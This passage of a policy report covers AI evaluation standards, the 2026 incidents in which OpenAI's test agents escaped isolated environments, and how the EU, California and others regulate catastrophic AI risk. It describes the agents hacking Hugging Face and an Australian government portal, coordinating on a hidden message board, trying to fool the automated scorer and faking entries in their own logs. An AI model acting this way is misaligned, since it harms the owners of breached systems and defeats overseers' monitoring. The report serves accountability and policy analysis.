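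### What would make results comparable

The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance recommends that evaluators define what a test is for, run models under the same settings, score the answers by the same criteria, keep logs, and try repeatedly to draw out a model's full ability.

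These recommendations would have prevented several of the disputes over the cases above. If evaluators had always named the exact version of a model, people would have avoided a false comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Reporting results both per attempt and over many attempts would let readers compare AISI's figures with OpenAI's. Evaluators should also report the computing budget, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. When a result depends on a contested choice, evaluators can follow METR's example of giving three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and publish the result under each option.

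Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details about weapons, hacking and ways around safeguards, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models on the answers. The public would therefore be unable to repeat tests of the most dangerous abilities, and institutes would have to check each other's work in confidence.

Evaluators also suggest settling some questions before the results come in. The METR post recommends that people register their predictions, as the forecasters did for the biology trial, and that companies think about which results would call for safeguards. France's institute advises its peers to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Before the next laboratory trial, a government and a developer could agree, for instance, that stronger safeguards will be required if the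 share of novices who succeed is at least 15 percentage points higher with AI than without it. The threshold would be a matter of judgement, but setting it in advance would prevent either side from choosing it to suit the result.

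## Did the incidents of 2026 bring views together?

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world before they accepted theoretical arguments about it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) broke into outside organisations' computers, although nobody had directed them to. If visible failures create agreement, the views of the parties to the dispute should have become more alike in the following months.

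### The breaches

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in environments meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

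OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In early July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The responders closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

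In the other well-documented case, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI told the Australian authorities it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. This agent was not taking a hacking test, so the hacking test in July cannot fully explain why agents break into systems.

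OpenAI later told investigators in California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-November it had made 27 of these cases public. The total is the company's own count of losses of control, not of successful attacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mentions incidents in which other companies' agents also improvised ways to exchange messages.

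### Two accounts of the July attack

OpenAI published its account on 26 August. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a joint report on how the agents had behaved.

They agree on most of the story. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, drove the attack. Many of its agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

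According to both accounts, many of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted. They kept going because they had found the published description of the test, which includes a further check on how a model arrived at its answer, and they wanted to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

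The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but adds that many continued because of what they inferred about the scorer. METR and Redwood think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers mattered less. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

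Hiding the answers better would help a lot if the agents were after answers. But if they were trying to deceive whatever was judging them, the problem extends to any test developers use to decide whether a model is safe. METR and Redwood found more evidence for the second explanation. Agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. All of these entries looked like experiments, and the reasoning the investigators read was about fooling the automated scorer, never people.

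The two accounts also give different impressions of how the agents behaved towards each other. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part in the attack, including one that called it "clearly unethical". METR and Redwood looked at the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary would probably overestimate how common refusal was.

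### What the outsiders could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

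Their access had several limits:

- OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May, the June breach in Australia if it was unrelated, and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- They could not run the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.
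- They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had itself taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

The investigators also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

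The most important limit is that METR and Redwood had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI attributes the incident to four habits that the models had picked up: cheating to gain rewards, persisting with hopeless tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting each other's goals. It also says that it had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and that if it had, an alert would have reached its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

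There is a fairly well-supported shared account of what the agents did, but the explanation of why they did it depends mostly on the company that trained them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months.

### One attack, several lessons

Hardly anyone disputes that the attack took place. People drew very different lessons from it.

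OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and concluded that present models are capable enough for loss-of-control incidents to happen. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The headline of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) expresses a common view among security professionals, who have seen companies ignore alerts before. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare breach minor.

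Bonta and OpenAI are partly talking about different things. Bonta is describing a failure to secure an AI system, which is an ordinary security problem whatever the system is like. OpenAI, in its more alarming passages, is describing the system itself, which determines how worried the public should be. Each has a reason for its emphasis. A prosecutor has to show that one company behaved badly, whereas the company would prefer the public to see a scientific problem that its competitors share.

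The July attack is ambiguous evidence about long-term risk. It supports those who expect capable systems to gather resources in pursuit of almost any goal, because the agents had been given a test to pass and they collected passwords, computing power and allies. It also undermines the idea that software does only what people tell it to do. But the agents never escaped in the way that worries people most. The attack on Hugging Face quickly subsided after it lost its main coordinators on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for systems with no clear path back to human control, and OpenAI regained control. The attack therefore does not refute their statement that current systems cannot yet pose that risk.

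It also does not resolve the best crux from the adversarial collaboration, which was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR and Redwood reported on acquiring resources but did not conclude that models could do all three. Their work did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

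People who interpret an event the same way can still end up further apart in their estimates. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person both think that a breach like this was 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 1.5. If they start at the two camps' medians, the sceptic moves from 0.12% to 0.18% and the concerned person from 20% to about 27%, so the gap between them grows by about seven percentage points.

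The sceptic would reach 1% only if the breach were more than eight times as likely in the dangerous world as in the other. That is hard to argue, because a company that tests strong hacking models in leaky environments would probably have such a breach in either world.

Nobody appears to have measured what forecasters concluded from the incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 closed nine days before the Medicare breach, so its results can serve as a baseline if the institute asks the same questions again.

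### Who moved

OpenAI's position changed the most visibly. In its August account, it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the account was published. OpenAI said this had significantly set back its research.

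A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, but OpenAI decided when to begin it and what would justify ending it. The company also published a rule that outsiders could use to check its conduct. When its monitors raise an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its environment and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI noticed within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI may not have classed the alert as most severe. If the allegation is true and OpenAI did class it that way, the company broke its rule less than a month after publishing it.

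Politicians asked more questions after the incidents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation on 10 September, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from members of both parties. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the incidents had damaged public trust in AI. The committee wants new legislation. The gaps it lists begin with the lack of any definition of unacceptable harms and thresholds, so it is asking for some of what a shared account of the risks still lacks. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee thinks that ministers should decide which risks society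 accepts and that the AI Security Institute should supply the evidence.

The breaches did not cause all of this activity. Australia's parliament set up its AI committee in August, before anyone there knew about the Medicare portal. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the US Senate's homeland security committee, plans early hearings on AI risks in response to an audit in which government investigators got four chatbots to help plan attacks (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*). The investigators ran those tests in the spring.

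The Trump administration shows less sign of changing its view. In November Donald Trump still opposed international regulation, though he was open to moderate safety rules. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks.

The campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November, demanding that they suspend further development and arguing that the companies cannot adequately control their systems. The Russian trade site Sostav reported the suit, citing MediaPost.

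Views converged more on a modest duty for AI companies to report break-ins by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring this, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Albanese's government and the British MPs also want such a rule. These parties support the same duty even though one thinks it has received a warning shot and another thinks it has suffered a minor hack.

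### Canberra's questions

The Australian case shows why they might. These are the main dates in the documents:

- *19 June*: the agent enters the Medicare portal.
- *12 August*: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of past runs.
- *10 September*: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
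- *11 September*: the agency's staff find the email in a daily check.
- *15 September*: they confirm that the weakness is real.

OpenAI therefore sent the email about four weeks after recording the breach and 83 days after the breach itself. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

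In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the parliamentary committee and apologised. The company admitted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). Kwon said that staff could now stop a training run if a model reached the internet in a way it should not. The committee, whose members come from both main parties, then advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). It added in its final report that these evaluators should have "employee-like access" (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). Such access would go well beyond the six days that METR and Redwood had.

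The hearing was an example of accountability without a shared view of the long-term risk. Members asked why OpenAI had been slow, and its representative had to answer in public. Neither required an estimate of the probability of extinction. But the consequences for OpenAI were weak. Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the company is not expected to face a penalty.

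The government was less open about its own part. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public learned about the unread email and the nine-day delay because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

US Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He said it was reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also cited recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), but his strongest charge, about the continued testing, does not depend on them. OpenAI's own report records that staff saw the alert in June and let the test continue, and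 a senator who dismissed the risk of extinction could press the company on that just as hard.

### Were these ordinary security failures?

If carelessness explains the breaches, governments may need only to enforce existing laws. Much of the evidence fits that explanation, which doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials, missed or dismissed several alerts, and restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong.

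California is testing this approach. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful or misleading business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. He argued that AI developers must operate safely and lawfully "like any business". OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That complaint is reasonable, but if the problem is that widely known, the attack is harder to call a surprise.

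Bonta calls the attack "predictable" and points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News. A court could therefore judge the company against its own warnings, without deciding whose view of the risk is right. But other companies may respond by publishing fewer warnings.

The existing law also has limits. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so cases as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe about $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits that METR and Redwood used in six days. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which would cost far more (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged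 Safety Failures*). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

Australia's existing law appears to have been insufficient. The agent took non-public government data without breaking any current law, according to HeadTopics, and OpenAI had no duty to report it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "did not know the computer was loaded". Ministers are considering an offence of failing to prevent such conduct, under which prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

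Ordinary law works best when harm has already happened and somebody can repair it. A judge can look at alerts, emails and server logs from the summer of 2026 and decide whether OpenAI secured its tests properly. But those records cannot show whether future systems will be so dangerous that four companies should stop building them now, as Public Citizen demands.

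## Laws and voluntary agreements

The EU and several US states have passed laws that require AI developers to assess the risk of severe harm, and companies have made similar voluntary commitments. These laws and commitments differ in whose account of the risk they adopt, who writes the assessment, who checks it, and what happens if a company doesn't comply.

| Arrangement | Whose account of the risk | Who writes the assessment | Who checks it | What follows from failure |
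|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the safety chapter of its code of practice | Legislators' and appointed experts', with four named risks | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; possible withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators', with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion | The developer | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General afterwards | Up to $1 million per violation |
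| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Legislators' | The developer | A state office in New York; in Illinois, auditors every year from 2028 | In New York, up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Private certifiers', with state approval | The developer | Certifiers; auditors on a state register | Loss of the certificate and its legal benefits |
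| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company's own | The developer | No appointed body | Damage to reputation |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, 2026 | The company's, open to challenge | The developer, perhaps with the evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Damage to reputation |
| White House accord, 2026 | The signatories', with a short list of dangers | The developer | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
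| US directive of June 2026 | The government's | No shared assessment published | No outside body named | Loss of access for foreign nationals |

### A definition in place of a consensus

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with *systemic risk*. The legal definition, in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It doesn't specify a number of deaths or a probability. Legislators used training computation as a stand-in, presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can change that threshold or designate other models as posing systemic risk.

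The code of practice is more specific and requires developers who sign it to always assess the same four risks, including loss of control. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Yoshua Bengio was one of the three chairs who led the drafting. He therefore helped lead the work on both the EU's working definition and the two international scientific assessments. The drafters also endorsed the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, a position held by one side in the dispute over evidence-based policy.

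California became the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI when it passed SB 53, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* pointed out. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it could plausibly hurt dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property and involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

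Whether OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It fell short of Bengio and colleagues' definition, but it probably met the code's, because OpenAI's first attempt to shut the agents out failed.

In California, developers would have to report it if it was a "critical safety incident". The law's text in AGORA lists four kinds. Three require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether that met the other conditions.

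Part of this gap is deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the drafters narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. They may have wanted to spare companies from reporting trivial failures. As a result, a company might lose control of hundreds of agents without having to tell the state.

Both definitions apply even to people who reject them. An executive who considers loss of control a fantasy must still assess it to follow the European code, and a campaigner who thinks 50 casualties is too high a threshold cannot make a Californian judge use a lower one. Legislators could write these rules without resolving the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is, because neither law includes an estimate.

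### A loss-of-control assessment in Europe

Suppose a developer that has signed the European code wants to release a new model and judges severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", as Anthropic did in its August Risk Report. It would go through these steps:

1. *Identifying the risk.* The developer has to include loss of control because the code lists it. If it leaves the risk out, the AI Office can point to the text.
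2. *Setting the limit.* The developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one its model has not reached, and justifies the level of risk it will accept. It must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days. Officials can question whether the levels are "appropriate", but they have no fixed limit to compare them with.
3. *Testing.* The developer uses methods that are at least state of the art. It also brings in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The evaluators can disagree with the developer but can't block the release.
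4. *Estimating.* The developer can state the probability in words or numbers. The drafters themselves give "unlikely" as an example, so "very unlikely" is an acceptable form of answer.
5. *Deciding.* The developer adds a safety margin and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. No official has to approve the decision.

The developer should send the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. The report should include the developer's reasons, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The Office may accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

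The EU's AI Office can test a model itself if a company's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). It can also appoint outside experts and request the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

If that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request further safeguards. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). The Commission may first negotiate with the company and make any commitments it offers legally binding (*Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). A company that refuses a request risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

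The Commission therefore needs evidence for a serious concern, but does not have to prove that "very unlikely" should have been 10% instead of 1%. This standard is workable for people who disagree about probabilities, though they could still disagree about what evidence is serious enough. The larger weakness is that millions of people may be using the model before officials finish their evaluation.

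### The same assessment in California

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so officials cannot reject a framework for being weak, although readers can criticise it.

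When the company releases the model, it publishes a summary of its assessment and of how much outsiders were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the original for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office has no power under SB 53 to stop the release or the internal use.

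The Attorney General can sue if a company broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something it was required to, or made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But a statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely called a catastrophe "very unlikely", and had done some testing to support this, would be very difficult to penalise for saying so, even if most experts disagreed.

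This arrangement favours vague promises. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if outside evaluators agree that the risk is low, while another promises to "consider" the evaluators' views. If both release models despite the evaluators' objections, only the first has broken its framework. A company can also weaken its promise in advance, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General can't punish it for doing so, though customers and journalists may.

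The penalties also differ greatly. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue even for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

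California's SB 53 is better than the EU's AI Act in one respect, because it explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around oversight. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. OpenAI's model in the July attack was a research model, so the company may be able to argue that the European rules did not apply.

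### Other state laws and bills

New York's legislators originally wrote their own definition of critical harm for the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amended act is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The penalty triples for a repeat violation. States are thus coming to share California's account of the risk through imitation, without any finding that its threshold was right.

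Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would fill the largest gap in SB 53. The audits will achieve less if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, because they could then find violations but not weaknesses in the framework itself.

Two California bills dealt with who should check AI systems. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. These bodies could set standards with more expertise than legislators have. But developers would choose among certifiers, and a lenient certifier might attract more business. The 2025 text of AB 1405 addressed part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence.

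### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

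METR's 2025 review covered published policies from 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories. That is a fairly good result for a voluntary promise, and it had legal consequences. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, and required them because not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

Besides publishing a framework, Anthropic promised in the Seoul agreement to stop whenever it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay a dangerous model only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The signatories appointed nobody to decide whether a change like this breaks the agreement, and Anthropic has faced criticism but no formal judgement.

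### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see training runs and internal discussions that never appear in a system card.

Evaluators who are given access can still lack independence or the right to publish, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed. The European code has stricter terms for outsiders who test models already on the market. These testers must be independent of the developer in finances and management, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If OpenAI and Anthropic adopted those terms for embedded evaluators, the public would have much more reason to trust their reports. The companies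 could still end the arrangement, because a pledge by two chief executives gives nobody a legal right of access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
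- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, an obvious reference to the summer's breaches. They did not set a threshold for any of the dangers or name a common auditor or testing method. They plan to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will largely write the tests they have to pass.

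Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It may be most useful as a draft for later legislation. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) by The Western Journal, a partisan outlet. They have already agreed on paper to outside auditors, which SB 53 does not require, so a legislator who wanted to make such auditors mandatory could cite the accord.

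The six companies did not need to agree on how large the risk was to sign, so the accord is a good example of Sunstein's agreement on particulars. The accord also has the usual weakness of procedural rules, since a company could carry out all four layers properly and still release a dangerous model.

### The directive of June 2026

The American government has also acted without agreement on the risk. Trump's executive order of 2 June was voluntary for developers and provided for much shorter access to their models than the 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

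Ten days later the government issued a compulsory export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic had published its own assessment of the models three days before the directive. The government and Anthropic do not appear to have published any assessment that both accepted.

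The directive is strong evidence that a state can restrict a model without first reaching a consensus, but it is a poor example of accountability. A company whose model is restricted needs to know which standard it failed to meet so that it can contest the finding or fix the problem. The government should also have to explain itself, and a legislature or court can't judge its reasons properly if it keeps them secret. Secrecy about a weapon-related capability may be justified, but officials could still give the evidence to judges or legislators in private.

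Nationality is also a crude measure of danger. The order shut out a Canadian hospital's security team as well as a foreign spy, but would not have stopped an American criminal. The order makes more sense if officials feared that foreign states would use the models than if they feared what the models might do by themselves.

The institute's forecasters had finished answering a question about government action two days earlier. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The June directive did not count because the models it covered were already public. Forecasters who expected a later restriction thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, or that governments would regulate how people use models rather than their release.

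### Enforcement to December 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

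Later requests concerned the summer's escapes. On 9 November, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that officials also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

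In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources acknowledged that the AI Act exempts research, but said officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The EU's ability to supervise models before they go on sale, when some of the most serious accidents could happen, may depend on that argument.

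Under draft procedural rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The long period is useful if evidence emerges slowly, but a fine in 2036 for a test in 2026 would do little to influence the models that companies build in the meantime.

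SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under it. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws. He may have had several reasons, but SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it would have been difficult to use in a case about a breach in which nobody was hurt. New York's law is not yet in force, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away.

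The AI-specific laws have led to questions and reports but, as far as is publicly known, no penalties. That is a weak record for their first months, but it is too early to call it a failure, because regulators normally ask for information before they punish anyone, and European regulators have only had the power to punish since August.

### Will the reports add up to a common record?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that the reports will gradually produce the shared evidence that governments have lacked since Bletchley. Under the European code, every signatory assesses the same four risks, describes its tests and updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. Each must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. After a few years, the AI Office could compare those forecasts with events to see which companies understood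 their own technology. The panels of outside experts don't have access to comparable information.

Incident reports could be even more useful. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian authorities about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. If the portal had been in Europe and the breach had counted as serious, the AI Office should have known more than three weeks sooner. Signatories also have to include any pattern of *near misses*, cases that could have become serious incidents but did not. Aviation regulators learn a lot from such reports because near misses are much more common than crashes.

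The opposing argument is that companies will produce large amounts of paperwork on their own terms, because they choose the thresholds, most of the tests and the words used to describe probability. In an open letter described by Uuk, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding European duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint about California, where enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

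California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. A company can't retaliate against an employee who is responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents and reports a substantial danger to the authorities. This part of the law doesn't cover an engineer on another team who notices the same problem, though the state's general whistleblower law may.

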